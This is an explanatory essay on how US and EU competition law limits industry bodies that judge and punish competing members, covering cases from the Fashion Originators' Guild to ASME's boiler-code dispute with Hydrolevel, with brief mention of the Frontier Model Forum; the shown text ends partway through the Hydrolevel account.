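# Antitrust limits on industry bodies that judge and sanction competitors' conduct

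## Why does competition law apply when an industry body judges its members?

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, forbids firms that ought to compete from agreeing to compete less, for example by fixing prices. An industry body is any association, standards organisation or forum whose members or decision-makers include competing firms, so it is a standing arrangement among competitors. Most of what such bodies do is harmless or useful, such as writing technical standards, training people, lobbying and collecting statistics. Some also judge firms or their products, as when a medical society expels a doctor or a certification body refuses to certify a boiler. A firm that is judged unfavourably may lose customers or suppliers, and the people who decided against it may work for its rivals. Competition law therefore applies, mainly through Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 in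 the United States and Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union.

The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the trade body of the leading AI developers. It does not rule on whether a member has kept to its safety framework, the document in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Whether such a ruling would break competition law is a separate question from whether fear of competition law explains why the Forum makes none.

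### When a body's decision is its members' agreement

Section 1 forbids contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade, so a firm acting alone cannot violate it. An industry body sued by a member it has punished can therefore argue that it is a single organisation, with its own name, staff and bylaws, and that it made its decision without agreeing with anyone.

The leading answer to the argument that an industry body and its members are a single enterprise is the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *American Needle, Inc. v. National Football League* (2010). Each of the league's 32 teams owns its own name, colours and logo. In 1963 the teams set up a company, National Football League Properties, to license these jointly, and for decades it licensed many makers of caps and shirts, including American Needle. In December 2000 the teams voted to let the company grant exclusive licences.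 Reebok got the headwear licence for all 32 teams for ten years, and American Needle lost its licence and sued. The league argued that the teams and their licensing company were one enterprise and so could not conspire with each other. The trial court and the federal appeals court in Chicago agreed, but the Supreme Court unanimously reversed.

Justice Stevens wrote for the Court that legal form does not settle the matter. Judges have to ask whether the arrangement joins separate economic actors with separate interests, so that the market loses independent centres of decision-making. A parent company and its wholly owned subsidiary are a single centre, so an agreement between them does not count as one under Section 1. The 32 football teams are separate centres. They have different owners and compete for fans and players, and the New Orleans Saints and the Indianapolis Colts are two possible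 suppliers of trademarks to a firm that makes hats.

The Court found the licensing company's own decisions a closer question, because the company had its own management and the teams shared most of its revenue equally. It still treated those decisions as the teams' joint action, because the teams controlled the company and each still owned its trademarks. The Court had treated Sealy, a mattress licensor, the same way in 1967, saying it looked to "the identity of the persons who act, rather than the label of their hats". In its 2010 opinion, the Court included trade groups and professional societies among the organisations whose form it had looked past. On this reasoning, it makes little difference that a committee of rivals ruling on a competitor acts in the association's name.

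None of this makes the decision unlawful. Courts decide whether there is an agreement before deciding whether it is unreasonable, and the Court sent the case back for the lower courts to decide the second question. The league's argument that football needs cooperation was relevant only to that second question. In the opinion's example, a nut and a bolt are useful only together, but Section 1 still covers an agreement between nut and bolt manufacturers.

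A later case about cash machines tested how far this goes. The banks that owned Visa and Mastercard had adopted rules that stopped cash-machine operators from charging less for withdrawals over cheaper networks. Visa and Mastercard argued that a venture acts alone when its members pursue the interests of the venture as a whole. Malone, Shinder and Kapoor, in *Brief of Amici Curiae Antitrust-Law Professors and Economists in Support of Respondents*, answered for 28 academics with a two-part test from the antitrust treatise of Phillip Areeda and Herbert Hovenkamp. Under this test, Section 1 applies if the members are separate businesses with interests of their own and the particular rule affects how they behave in their own markets. A decision that has no effect on the members' market behaviour belongs to the association alone. Their example is again the football licensing company, which probably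 limits no competition between teams when it merely promotes the league's brand.

The brief is advocacy for the plaintiffs. Other law professors, supporting Visa and Mastercard, told the Court that the few rulings against association members involved competitors who had deliberately distorted a standard, sometimes by lies or bribes, and had shut a firm out of the market. The Court dismissed the case in November 2016 without settling the dispute, after Visa and Mastercard had changed their argument. The dismissal left in place an appeals court ruling that let the suit proceed. The brief's position seems stronger on the text of *American Needle*. The football league in that case had also argued that its teams were serving the common interest of the league, and the Court replied that the members of any cartel have a common interest.

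The test applies to each decision separately, so the same association can pass it for one decision and fail it for another. Choosing a venue for the annual conference is the association's own act, but a rule that members must stop supplying anyone the ethics committee has censured is an agreement among the members. Removing the competitors from the board afterwards doesn't necessarily help. The banks gave up direct control of Visa and Mastercard when the two companies sold shares to the public, but the fee rules stayed in place, and an appeals court held that the plaintiffs had still adequately alleged an agreement among the banks.

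Merely belonging to an association is not enough. Malone and colleagues themselves accept an earlier ruling that threw out a complaint which alleged little more than that banks part-owned and helped to manage the card networks and charged the fees the networks set. *Collaboration Guidelines* (2026), a letter to the US competition agencies from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the Business Roundtable and 50 other trade associations, cites several appeals courts to the same effect. The associations have an obvious interest, but the case law supports them on this point. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of those agencies, regards most trade association activity as good for competition or neutral, but adds that dealings which would be illegal between competitors are still illegal when an association carries them out.

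### How US courts decide whether the agreement is unlawful

Read literally, Section 1 would outlaw a partnership between two plumbers, so courts condemn only unreasonable restraints. One of their two main ways of identifying these is the per se rule, under which a court condemns certain kinds of agreement without examining their effects or hearing a justification. The usual cases are price-fixing, bid-rigging and dividing up markets. The Supreme Court reserves the rule for restraints that judges know well enough to predict that they would strike them down in all or almost all instances. The rule also covers some group boycotts, in which firms agree to refuse to deal with another firm or to cut it off from something it needs.

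Courts judge nearly everything else under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. The U.S. Supreme Court applied the rule's three steps to an industry body in *National Collegiate Athletic Assn. v. Alston* (2021). Athletes had challenged limits on what colleges could give them, set by the association that writes and enforces the rules of American college sport.

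1. The plaintiff must prove a substantial harm to competition. The athletes did so easily: the colleges together controlled the market for their labour, and the caps held pay below what competition would have produced.
2. The defendant must then show that the restraint has some benefit for competition. The association said that fans value amateur sport. The trial judge found most of its evidence weak, but accepted that a bar on unlimited payments unrelated to education might help to keep college sport distinct from the professional game.
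3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that substantially less restrictive rules would bring the same benefit. The athletes managed this for the caps on education-related benefits, such as graduate scholarships and tutoring, and failed for the others.

The Supreme Court upheld the judgment but said that a defendant does not have to choose the least restrictive rule possible. The caps were unlawful because they were far stricter than their purpose required.

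According to a count that a group of professors gave the Court in the same case, 809 of the 897 rule-of-reason cases that courts decided from 1977 onwards, or 90%, ended because the plaintiff had not shown a substantial harm to competition. This requirement is a large part of an industry body's protection when it disciplines a firm, because the firm has to show damage to competition in a market and not just its own lost sales.

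Much therefore depends on market power, the ability to raise prices or exclude rivals without losing so much business that doing so becomes unprofitable. In one case that the Court cited with approval, a van line's network held between 5.1% and 6% of its market, and that small share was almost enough to decide the case in the van line's favor. A body whose members make up most of an industry cannot use that defense.

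In guidelines issued in 2000, the US agencies said they would not normally challenge a collaboration whose participants held 20% or less of each affected market. They withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and opened an inquiry into a replacement on 23 February 2026, according to Mondaq's *DOJ And FTC Seek Public Input For Guidance On Business Collaborations*. They were still working on the replacement on 1 July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). The 52 trade associations want the new text to include a safety zone for membership and joint advocacy, and favorable language on training, standard-setting and reasonable information-sharing. They did not ask for protection when an association disciplines a member.

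In *Alston*, the Supreme Court told the college sports association that a defendant who wants complete exemption from the Sherman Act has to ask Congress. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption for a different purpose, to let them slow down development together.

### Who can sue in the US, and what they can win

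The Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private parties can all take legal action against an industry body or its members. The Justice Department brings civil suits, and only it can bring criminal charges under the Sherman Act. According to the FTC's guide to the antitrust laws, the maximum penalties are $100 million for a company (more if the conspirators' gains or the victims' losses were large enough), and $1 million and ten years in prison for an individual. Prosecutors usually keep to clear and intentional violations such as price-fixing, so criminal charges over a badly run disciplinary hearing are unlikely. The FTC enforces the FTC Act, which covers everything the Sherman Act forbids and somewhat more, and it usually orders the offender to stop. The FTC explains that state attorneys general can sue under federal law on behalf of their residents or the state as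 a purchaser, and can also sue under their own states' laws.

Industry bodies probably worry most about private plaintiffs, because these include the firms they have just punished. Anyone whose business or property suffers from an antitrust violation can ask a court to stop it, and can recover three times the proven loss (treble damages), plus the cost of the suit and a reasonable lawyer's fee.

Liability is also joint and several, so the plaintiff may collect the whole sum from any one participant. If six members of an association unlawfully shut out a rival and cost it $50 million, the judgment is $150 million plus fees, and the rival can collect all of it from the richest of the six.

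A member that pays the full damages cannot make the other members pay their share. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Texas Industries, Inc. v. Radcliff Materials, Inc.* (1981) settled this point. A construction firm had sued a ready-mixed concrete maker in New Orleans for conspiring to raise prices, and the maker wanted its alleged fellow conspirators to contribute if it lost. The Court unanimously refused. It found no right to contribution in the statutes, took treble damages as a sign that Congress wanted to punish conspirators rather than lighten their liability, and left any change to Congress. It acknowledged the concern that heavy penalties might deter firms from making lawful agreements. Opponents of contribution had welcomed the risk that any one conspirator might bear the whole loss, which they likened to Russian roulette.

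A large company that sits on an industry body's disciplinary panel with several small ones takes on most of the financial risk of the panel's decisions, even if it had the least to gain from them.

### The European rule

Article 101 forbids agreements between firms, concerted practices, and decisions by associations of firms where they may affect trade between member states and restrict competition. Because the treaty mentions associations, the question in *American Needle* does not arise in quite the same form in Europe. Even a recommendation can count as a decision. In 1987 the EU's Court of Justice held that a German insurers' association had made a decision when it recommended higher fire-insurance premiums. The association called the recommendation non-binding, but the court found that it reflected a resolve to coordinate the members' conduct.

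An authority can then show the restriction in either of two ways. A restriction by object is conduct harmful enough by its nature that the authority need not prove its effects, and price-fixing is again the standard example. Otherwise the authority must show a restriction by effect, by comparing the market with what it would have been without the decision. The Court of Justice has warned against defining restrictions by object too broadly. In 2014 it overturned a ruling that had found one in fees the French bank-card association planned to charge some of its member banks.

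A firm or association can defend a restriction under Article 101(3) if it proves that the arrangement improves production or distribution or promotes technical or economic progress, that consumers get a fair share of the benefit, that the restriction is indispensable to that benefit, and that competition survives in a substantial part of the market. This resembles the American rule of reason, except that the defendant must show that a less restrictive rule would not have worked, whereas in the US the plaintiff must show that one would have. But European law has no true per se rule, since even a price-fixer may in principle attempt the 101(3) defence, though it will almost certainly fail. Some association rules escape Article 101 before this stage, under the Wouters test, if they are necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim.

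The European Commission and the national competition authorities enforce the article. The Commission can fine a firm up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. If an association's offence concerns its members' business, the limit is 10% of the combined turnover of the members active in the affected market. National courts treat a prohibited decision as void and award damages to those it harmed. The damages compensate for the loss and are not tripled, and a firm that pays more than its share can recover the excess from the other firms liable.

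### Five stages of judging a member

An industry body that polices its members does five kinds of work, and each raises a competition concern of its own.

1. Rule: members can write a standard that suits their own products and shuts out a rival's.
2. Complaint: a firm can use the procedure to tie up or discredit a competitor.
3. Investigation: confidential information about one member's business may reach its rivals.
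4. Finding: competitors decide whether a firm met the rule, and customers may act on their verdict.
5. Sanction: a fine, an expulsion or a joint refusal to deal may amount to a group boycott.

The FTC warns that an association's rules, codes and bylaws can themselves violate antitrust law, so a body may be breaking the law before anyone has complained. Investigating a member creates a less obvious risk, because it can involve sharing information among competitors. The FTC prefers shared data to be old, pooled and held by an independent third party. It cites a safety zone from the agencies' health-care policy statements, which covered data more than three months old from at least five participants, none of them accounting for more than 25% of a statistic or recognisable in it. The agencies withdrew those statements in 2023, but the reasoning behind them is still a fair guide to what worries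 regulators. An inquiry into whether one firm broke a rule can't rely on old, pooled data, because it concerns a single named company and usually its current conduct. The investigating body can still use an independent third party, by having outsiders gather the evidence and keep it from the firm's competitors.

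## When is it unlawful for competitors to punish a firm together?

An industry body that expels a member, or tells its members to stop dealing with a firm, may be organising a group boycott. In the mid-twentieth century, American courts condemned most boycotts without considering the boycotters' justifications. Today they usually first ask how much power the boycotters have and whether the punished firm lost something it needs to compete. The law changed over four cases between 1941 and 1985, involving dresses, gas burners, securities dealers and office supplies.

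### The dressmakers' private courts

The members of the Fashion Originators' Guild of America made medium-priced and expensive dresses. Once a dress was on sale, other manufacturers copied it and usually sold the copy for less. The Guild admitted that the designs had no patent or copyright protection, but it called the copying "style piracy" and set up a system to stop it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Fashion Originators' Guild of America v. FTC* (1941) and the Second Circuit's earlier ruling, *Fashion Originators Guild v. Federal Trade Com'n* (1940), describe how the system worked.

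1. Members registered their designs with the Guild's Design Registration Bureau, and a "Piracy Committee" decided which of them counted as original.
2. Shoppers employed by the Guild visited stores around the country, including stores that had refused to cooperate, and reported any copies of registered designs.
3. Guild tribunals decided whether a suspect dress was a copy, and other tribunals heard appeals.
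4. A retailer with copies on its racks had to stop selling them, or it would get no more dresses of any sort from any Guild member.
5. The Guild put the names of uncooperative retailers on red cards and cooperative ones on white cards, then sent both sets to the manufacturers, who were to sell only to the white-card stores.
6. The Guild audited its own members' books and fined those who broke the rules, for instance by selling to a red-card store. It imposed one fine of $1,500 and told the membership that a further violation would cost $5,000.

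About 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate, more than half of them only because the Guild threatened to cut off their supplies. The threat was credible because, as the U.S. Supreme Court found, most stores had to stock some of the members' dresses. In 1936 the Guild's 176 dress manufacturers sold more than 38% of all women's garments with a wholesale price of $6.75 or more, and more than 60% of those at $10.75 or more. The Second Circuit used the Guild's own, lower figures for 1935, which were 42% of the dresses above $10.75 and 10% of those in the price band below. Some textile firms also joined in and sold cloth only to dressmakers who dealt only with cooperating stores.

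The FTC ordered the Guild to stop, and declined to hear much of its evidence about the damage that copying did. Judge Learned Hand upheld the order for the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court in New York, and the Supreme Court unanimously agreed. The Guild argued that it had not fixed prices, limited output or lowered quality, but Justice Black replied that the antitrust laws cover more than those practices. The Guild's plan left dressmakers with fewer stores to sell to and stores with fewer dressmakers to buy from. It also subjected firms that refused to cooperate to an organised boycott, required members to open their private business affairs to the Guild, and aimed to suppress competition from copies.

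Black's objection also went beyond economics. He called the Guild "an extra-governmental agency" that wrote rules for interstate commerce and ran its own tribunals to punish people who broke them. Congress has the power to regulate interstate commerce, and it had left dress designs free to copy. The Guild had in effect made its own law against copying and enforced it with its own inspectors, judges and fines. Its elaborate procedure, which included a right of appeal, did not help it, because Black counted the tribunals as part of the offence.

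The Guild's main defence was that its methods were reasonable and necessary to protect manufacturers, workers, retailers and customers from the harm of copying. The Court held that the FTC was right not to hear this evidence because, given the Guild's purpose and power, the reasonableness of its methods mattered no more than the reasonableness of a price fixed by a cartel. The Guild also argued that copying was a tort, a civil wrong for which a victim can sue. Black answered that state law decided this, and that even if every state treated copying as a tort, competitors could not combine to suppress it by restraining trade in violation of federal law. An industry body therefore cannot defend a boycott just by showing that the firm it punished had done something wrong.

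Judge Hand had been slightly more lenient, treating a boycott as unlawful unless the boycotters could justify it. He thought dressmakers could jointly refuse to supply a retailer who knowingly bought dresses made from designs that someone had obtained by bribery or another crime, by breach of contract, or before the designer had put them on the market. He wrote these exceptions into the order, and nobody challenged them in the Supreme Court. The Court therefore upheld an order that allowed such boycotts, although Black's remark about torts weighs against allowing them.

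Hand and Black also treated the Guild's size differently. Hand thought its market share irrelevant, because each design is unique and the Guild was trying to monopolise every one of them. Black described the members' "commanding position" and listed the Guild's potential power among his reasons for condemning them. By 1985 the boycotters' power had become central to the test.

### A seal of approval and a gas supply

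The dressmakers openly set out to destroy a rival way of doing business. A body that tests products for safety has a much more respectable purpose, but it can do the same damage if its members enforce the results. This was the allegation in the U.S. Supreme Court case *Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Co.* (1961). Radiant Burners, of Lombard, Illinois, made a ceramic gas burner for heating houses. The American Gas Association tested gas equipment and put a seal of approval on whatever passed. Radiant Burners sued the association and ten of its members, which were pipeline companies, gas distributors and makers of competing burners.

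Radiant Burners (1958) said in its complaint that the association's laboratories claimed to test equipment for utility, durability and safety, but followed no valid, unvarying and objective standards. The company said that its competitors influenced the tests and that the association had improperly refused to approve its burner. Two of the gas distributors then refused to supply gas for the burner because it lacked the association's seal of approval.

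The trial court dismissed Radiant Burners' complaint for failing to state a valid claim, and an appeals court agreed. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed in a short unsigned opinion, as the federal government had urged. It reasoned that, however good the burner was, the company could not sell it to people who could not buy gas for it. The justices relied on *Klor's v. Broadway-Hale*, a 1959 case in which a small appliance shop said that a larger rival had persuaded manufacturers to stop supplying it. The Court held in that case that an agreement to cut off a trader does not become lawful because the trader is too small for its loss to noticeably affect the market. Radiant Burners did not have to allege any wider harm to the public, only to describe a violation and show that it had damaged the company.

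The decision is narrow. The justices were deciding only whether the case could go ahead, so they assumed that the allegations were true. They never found that the association had rigged its tests, and they did not say what would follow if it had tested the burner fairly and found it dangerous. The unlawful act they identified was the refusal to supply gas. The company would have had a weaker case if the association had only withheld its seal and let the distributors decide for themselves, because the law is more lenient toward a finding alone than toward a finding that carries a penalty.

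For a firm that needs approval, though, a finding can be hard to distinguish from a sanction. The association's refusal to grant a seal was a judgment about a product, but it became a sanction when two distributors made the seal a condition of supplying gas. To connect the association's judgment to the distributors' refusal to supply gas, the company's lawyers had to allege that the association and its members were acting on a common plan.

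### The stock exchange that would not give its reasons

Harold Silver owned two securities firms in Dallas, one dealing mainly in municipal bonds and the other in corporate securities that traded outside the exchanges. Neither was a member of the New York Stock Exchange, but both relied on private telephone lines to firms that were, because a dealer who gets prices late loses business. Members needed the Exchange's approval for such lines, and in the summer of 1958 it temporarily approved Silver's.

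On 12 February 1959 the Exchange disapproved the lines and ordered its members to disconnect them, without warning Silver. By the beginning of March he had lost all his Exchange-controlled lines to member firms, as well as his stock ticker service. He asked for an explanation by phone, by letter and in person in New York, but officials repeatedly told him that the Exchange did not disclose its reasons. According to the lawsuit, his corporate securities firm soon stopped operating and his bond firm shrank badly.

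The case reached the U.S. Supreme Court as *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963). Unlike the dressmakers, the Exchange had a legal duty to police its members. The Securities Exchange Act of 1934 required it to have rules for expelling, suspending and disciplining them. The justices accepted that the rules about telephone lines were part of this duty, since a member who traded with a dishonest outside dealer could harm investors and damage public confidence in the Exchange.

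Justice Goldberg wrote that in an ordinary industry, with no such statute, cutting off the lines would have been a per se violation of the Sherman Act, because it was a group boycott that took away a service Silver's firms needed to compete. The members could not excuse themselves as merely obeying the Exchange, because they had agreed to obey it when they joined. Goldberg made this point in a footnote, but it matters to any association whose bylaws bind members to carry out its disciplinary decisions, because agreeing to the bylaws can count as the agreement that Section 1 requires.

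The Court then considered whether the 1934 Act excused the boycott. Congress had not exempted exchanges from the antitrust laws, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator, could not review how an exchange applied its rules in a particular case. The Court therefore gave exchanges implied immunity only where the Act's purposes required it. The Exchange could not claim that immunity, because punishing an outsider without telling him the charge or hearing his answer served none of those purposes.

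Goldberg reasoned that people who have to state their accusations openly are less likely to make ones they cannot support, and that the accused firm can often clear up a mistake. He added that reasons given at the time help a court tell later whether a body was enforcing its rules or getting rid of a competitor. The Exchange worried that disclosure would expose it and its informants to defamation suits. The Court answered that defamation law already gives some protection to such communications, and that the Exchange could limit the hearing to the parties and the necessary witnesses. Hearings would not be a great burden either, since the Exchange already gave them to its own members.

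The majority never considered whether the Exchange had good reasons for acting, although it had disclosed most of them by then. They thought nobody can know afterwards how a hearing that was never held would have turned out, so a firm should not have to prove that it would have won. Justice Stewart, joined by Justice Harlan, objected that this had very little to do with antitrust. He said a swindler could collect treble damages from an exchange that had cut him off without a hearing, and the exchange would not be allowed to prove that he was a swindler. Stewart would have protected any action an exchange took in good faith to carry out its statutory duty, and he warned that self-regulation could not work under a constant threat of antitrust penalties.

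Stewart's criticism is strong as a matter of antitrust theory, because a boycott does the same harm to competition whether or not the victim had a hearing. But Goldberg wrote that the antitrust laws did not themselves require notice and a hearing. In his view, the Exchange had broken the law by organising a boycott, and had lost its only possible excuse by acting unfairly. On this reading, *Silver* concerns bodies that Congress has given a self-regulatory role, and has little bearing on ordinary trade associations. Some courts later overlooked that qualification.

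### An expulsion without a hearing

Northwest Wholesale Stationers was a buying cooperative of about 100 office-supply retailers in the Pacific Northwest. It charged members and non-members the same prices, but at the end of each year it paid its profits to members as a rebate on their purchases, which lowered their costs. It also provided warehousing, so small shops could get some of the savings that large ones get.

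Pacific Stationery had been a member since 1958. It sold both wholesale and retail, a combination the cooperative banned in 1974 but allowed existing members such as Pacific to continue. In 1977 a controlling share of Pacific changed hands, and the new owners did not formally tell the cooperative's directors, apparently in breach of its bylaws. In 1978 the members voted to expel Pacific without notice, a hearing or an explanation. Pacific believed they were punishing it for its wholesale business, while the cooperative blamed the failure to report the new owners. The minutes of the directors' meeting did not settle which explanation was correct.

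Pacific sued, arguing that its expulsion without any procedure was a group boycott and illegal per se. The trial judge applied the rule of reason, found no harm to competition and ruled for the cooperative. The federal appeals court for the western states reversed, holding the expulsion illegal per se. The Robinson-Patman Act, a law against price discrimination, lets cooperatives pay rebates only to members, and the court took this as permission for cooperatives to regulate themselves. It read *Silver* to mean that a body with such permission loses its protection if it acts without a hearing.

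The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this reasoning in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers, Inc. v. Pacific Stationery and Printing Co.* (1985). The provision about rebates is a narrow exception to the rules on price discrimination, and it does not give cooperatives a regulatory duty like that of stock exchanges. Without such a duty, the lack of a hearing cannot decide the antitrust question, because a hearing would not save an expulsion that was illegal per se, and the lack of one would not make any other expulsion illegal per se.

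The remaining question was whether expulsion from a cooperative is illegal per se, without an inquiry into its actual effects. Justice Brennan found that the Court's earlier boycott cases usually involved firms trying to weaken a competitor by denying it business relationships it needed, or by pressing its suppliers or customers to do so. The boycott often cut the victim off from a supply, facility or market it could not compete without, and the boycotters often dominated their market. They generally had no plausible argument that the boycott made the market more efficient. Brennan added that a boycott need not have every one of these features to be illegal per se.

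Expelling a member from a buying group is less suspicious. The group helps small retailers compete and needs rules to keep working, so a vote to expel someone for breaking them does not by itself suggest a plan to reduce competition. The Court therefore held that judges should use the rule of reason unless the plaintiff shows that the cooperative has market power, or exclusive access to something essential for effective competition. Pacific had focused entirely on the lack of a hearing and had shown neither.

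Pacific also had little evidence of harm. In its last year of membership, it received about $10,000 in rebates, or roughly 0.13% of its sales of about $7.6 million. It was bigger than the cooperative, which sold $5.8 million of goods that year.

The Court reversed the appeals court's judgment but did not declare the expulsion lawful. The appeals judges had condemned it per se, so they had never reviewed the trial judge's finding that it did not harm competition. The Court sent the case back for that review. Pacific could still have won by showing that the finding was wrong, but the record contained almost nothing about the expulsion's effect on competition.

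### When a joint punishment is illegal today

Under the 1985 test, a court asks whether the punishing body has market power or controls something a firm needs to compete. If not, the court applies the rule of reason to an expulsion, and the expelled firm will probably lose, as most plaintiffs do under that rule.

If a body has market power or exclusive access to something firms need to compete, judges may apply the per se rule but do not have to. The Court said that judges cannot presume harm without proof of such power or access, but it did not say that this proof is always enough. The purpose of the body's own rule and the way the body enforces it may still affect which test a judge chooses. A body that covers nearly a whole industry is therefore likely to face a serious argument over the per se rule, even if its own rules are sensible.

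The test has no fixed market-share threshold, and even a small body can control something indispensable. In *Radiant Burners*, it did not matter how many of the country's distributors refused to supply gas, as long as the customers had no other source.

The type of punishment matters too. Expulsion takes away what the body itself provides, such as a rebate or a vote. A joint refusal to deal takes away each member's business, which firms would normally compete for. For example, if an association of crane-hire firms covering most of a region expels a member for ignoring its safety rules, that firm loses the association's benefits. If the remaining members also agree not to deal with it, it loses their business too.

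- If the expelled firm loses only a training discount, a court would almost certainly apply the rule of reason, because the firm can train its staff elsewhere.
- If building sites accept only cranes that carry the association's inspection certificate, and the firm can no longer get one, the association controls something essential and may face the per se rule.
- If the members agree not to hire out cranes to any builder who uses the expelled firm, they are doing what the dressmakers did, and the safety record of the expelled firm is unlikely to save them.

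In *NYNEX v. Discon* (1998), the Court also limited the per se rule for boycotts to agreements among direct competitors. A single buyer that drops one supplier in favour of another falls outside the rule, even if its motives are bad. The limit rarely helps a trade association, since its members usually compete with each other, but it may matter when customers, academics or insurers make a body's decisions instead of rivals.

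### How much a fair hearing still counts

*Silver* and *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* are consistent in principle, and the Court distinguished *Silver* in 1985 without overruling it. A body that acts without notice and a hearing cannot defend itself by citing a statutory duty to regulate itself. If a body does not rely on such a duty, its liability under the Sherman Act depends on the effect of its conduct, and the lack of a hearing alone does not make it liable.

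It is less clear whether unfair procedure counts as evidence under the rule of reason. The 1985 decision establishes only that it does not turn an otherwise lawful expulsion into a per se violation. Stewart's dissent supports giving it no weight, since he thought arbitrary conduct was different from anticompetitive conduct. Goldberg's practical arguments support counting it, because a judge has more trouble telling whether a body was protecting its rules or its members' sales when the body hides its reasons. Counting it seems more useful to a court that has to decide on the evidence. At the second step of the rule of reason, the body has to show some benefit to competition, which can be awkward when, as in Northwest, the minutes don't record why the members voted as they did. A hearing with recorded reasons would have helped the cooperative if its reason was the one it gave in court.

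It is also unsettled what a fair procedure requires. The U.S. Supreme Court called for notice of the charge and a chance to reply if the firm requests one in time. It said that a body could hold the hearing quickly when investors were at risk, but Stewart thought that some cases might require action before any hearing. The majority did not say how closely a judge should examine a decision reached after a proper hearing. It mentioned arbitrariness, good faith and reasonableness as possible standards but did not choose among them.

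A badly treated firm may also have a claim under state law. In *Silver* the Court listed state-court decisions in which judges had allowed damages against private associations for denying fair procedure, without asking whether the association's decision was right. The decisions went back to 1904 and came from states including California, New York and Texas. Many of the defendants were trade unions, and others were fraternal or benevolent societies. The legal theories varied, and a trade association might persuade a judge that they don't apply to it. But an industry body that expels a member without a hearing could defeat the antitrust claim on the reasoning of *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* and still lose under state law.

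## Who is liable when rivals steer an industry body's judgment?

The dressmakers' guild and the stock exchange acted against outsiders on behalf of their members as a whole. Sometimes only one or two members want a rival judged unfavourably, and they get their way by misusing a committee post or packing a meeting. The U.S. Supreme Court dealt with a misused committee post in a 1982 case about boiler parts, and with a packed meeting in a 1988 case about the tubing that carries electrical wires. The industry body had to pay in the boiler case, and the manufacturer that had packed the meeting had to pay in the tubing case.

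### A boiler code that became law

The U.S. Supreme Court's *American Soc'y of Mechanical Eng'rs v. Hydrolevel Corp* (1982) concerned the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME), a non-profit that then had more than 90,000 members. Engineers join as individuals, not as representatives of their employers, and over 10,000 of them volunteered on the committees that write and interpret its codes. The codes are advisory, but according to the Court, 46 states and all but one of the Canadian provinces had adopted ASME's boiler and pressure vessel code.

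A boiler that runs short of water can overheat or explode. The code therefore required every heating boiler to have a device that cuts off the fuel when the water falls to the lowest visible part of the boiler's glass gauge. McDonnell & Miller, a Chicago company, had dominated the market for these cutoffs for decades. Its version used a floating bulb that sank with the water and tripped a switch. In 1965 a much smaller company, Hydrolevel, began making a cutoff with a fixed electrical probe, which stopped the fuel when the water no longer covered the probe. Because boiling water surges and bubbles, the probe was likely to cut off the fuel while the boiler still had plenty of water. Hydrolevel prevented this by adding a delay of 60 to 90 seconds.

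A delay is safe if the probe sits high enough above the bottom of the gauge that the fuel still stops in time. In early 1971 Brooklyn Union Gas, which had bought McDonnell & Miller's cutoffs for years, decided to switch to Hydrolevel's.

### How McDonnell & Miller got its ruling

John James, a vice president of McDonnell & Miller, was also vice chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the rules on heating boilers. T. R. Hardin, an executive at the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, chaired the subcommittee. According to *ASME vs. Hydrolevel Corp* (1995), a teaching case from Texas A&M University, James and his company's sales chief, Eugene Mitchell, discussed the problem with Hardin over dinner. They decided to ask ASME whether a cutoff with a time delay met its code. James and Hardin then helped draft a letter that they thought would get a negative answer.

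The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Hydrolevel Corporation v. the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc* (1981) reproduces the question, which was whether the cutoff had to operate as soon as the water reached the bottom of the gauge or could be delayed until the water had fallen below that point. The letter did not mention Hydrolevel, or the possibility that a cutoff with a delay might still operate in time.

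Mitchell signed the letter and sent it to the society on 12 April 1971. W. Bradford Hoyt, the staff member who handled such questions, passed it to Hardin, who chaired the relevant subcommittee. A chairman could answer without consulting his subcommittee if he treated the reply as an "unofficial communication". Hardin, who had helped to write the question, did so. Hoyt signed the reply without checking it and sent it out on ASME stationery on 29 April. It said that a cutoff must operate at once when the water reaches the bottom of the gauge, and that with a delay there was no positive assurance that the water would not fall to a dangerous level. The appeals judges pointed out that this conclusion ignored the position of the probe.

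McDonnell & Miller put the reply in a booklet for its sales force, titled "The Opposition-Who They Are, How to Beat Them", and its salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's product did not meet the code. ASME had not penalized Hydrolevel or told anyone to stop buying from it, but customers trusted ASME's opinion on boiler safety.

This was part of a pattern at McDonnell & Miller. In 1973 one of its executives recommended keeping James on because he was good at getting code-writing organisations to "'legislate' in favor of M&M products". The executive called this a planned strategy and credited it with the company's market share of more than 70%.

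### What ASME did about the complaint

Hydrolevel learned of the reply in January 1972 from a former customer and asked ASME for a copy. ASME sent the text but, following its usual policy, did not say who had asked the question. In March, Hydrolevel's president demanded that ASME send a correction to everyone who might have received the reply.

Hardin had resigned and James had replaced him as chairman before the subcommittee discussed the complaint in May. James stepped aside as chairman for that discussion, but the next day he reported the subcommittee's recommendation to the main committee and suggested a paragraph for the reply. On 9 June the society wrote to Hydrolevel that its code did not prohibit time delays. The letter included James's paragraph, which warned that the delay had to end and the fuel had to stop before the water fell below the visible part of the gauge.

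The appeals court called this letter a retraction. The Supreme Court gave it less weight, noting that the letter also "confirmed the intent" of the original reply and that Hydrolevel continued to meet resistance from customers.

In July 1974 the *Wall Street Journal* reported Hydrolevel's difficulties and implied that James had a conflict of interest. ASME's Professional Practice Committee investigated and decided that the society's officials had acted properly, because it never learned that James had helped write the question. James revealed his role to a U.S. Senate subcommittee in March 1975 and testified that he had destroyed his correspondence with Hardin after Hoyt told him about the newspaper's investigation. Hydrolevel sued McDonnell & Miller, Hartford and ASME in August 1975. In early 1979 it sold all its assets except the lawsuit for $86,000.

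### Why the society was liable

McDonnell & Miller settled for $725,000 and Hartford for $75,000. Tara Hoke, general counsel of the American Society of Civil Engineers, wrote in 2011 that ASME declined to settle because it did not think it should be held responsible for volunteers who acted without its authority. ASME went to trial alone and lost.

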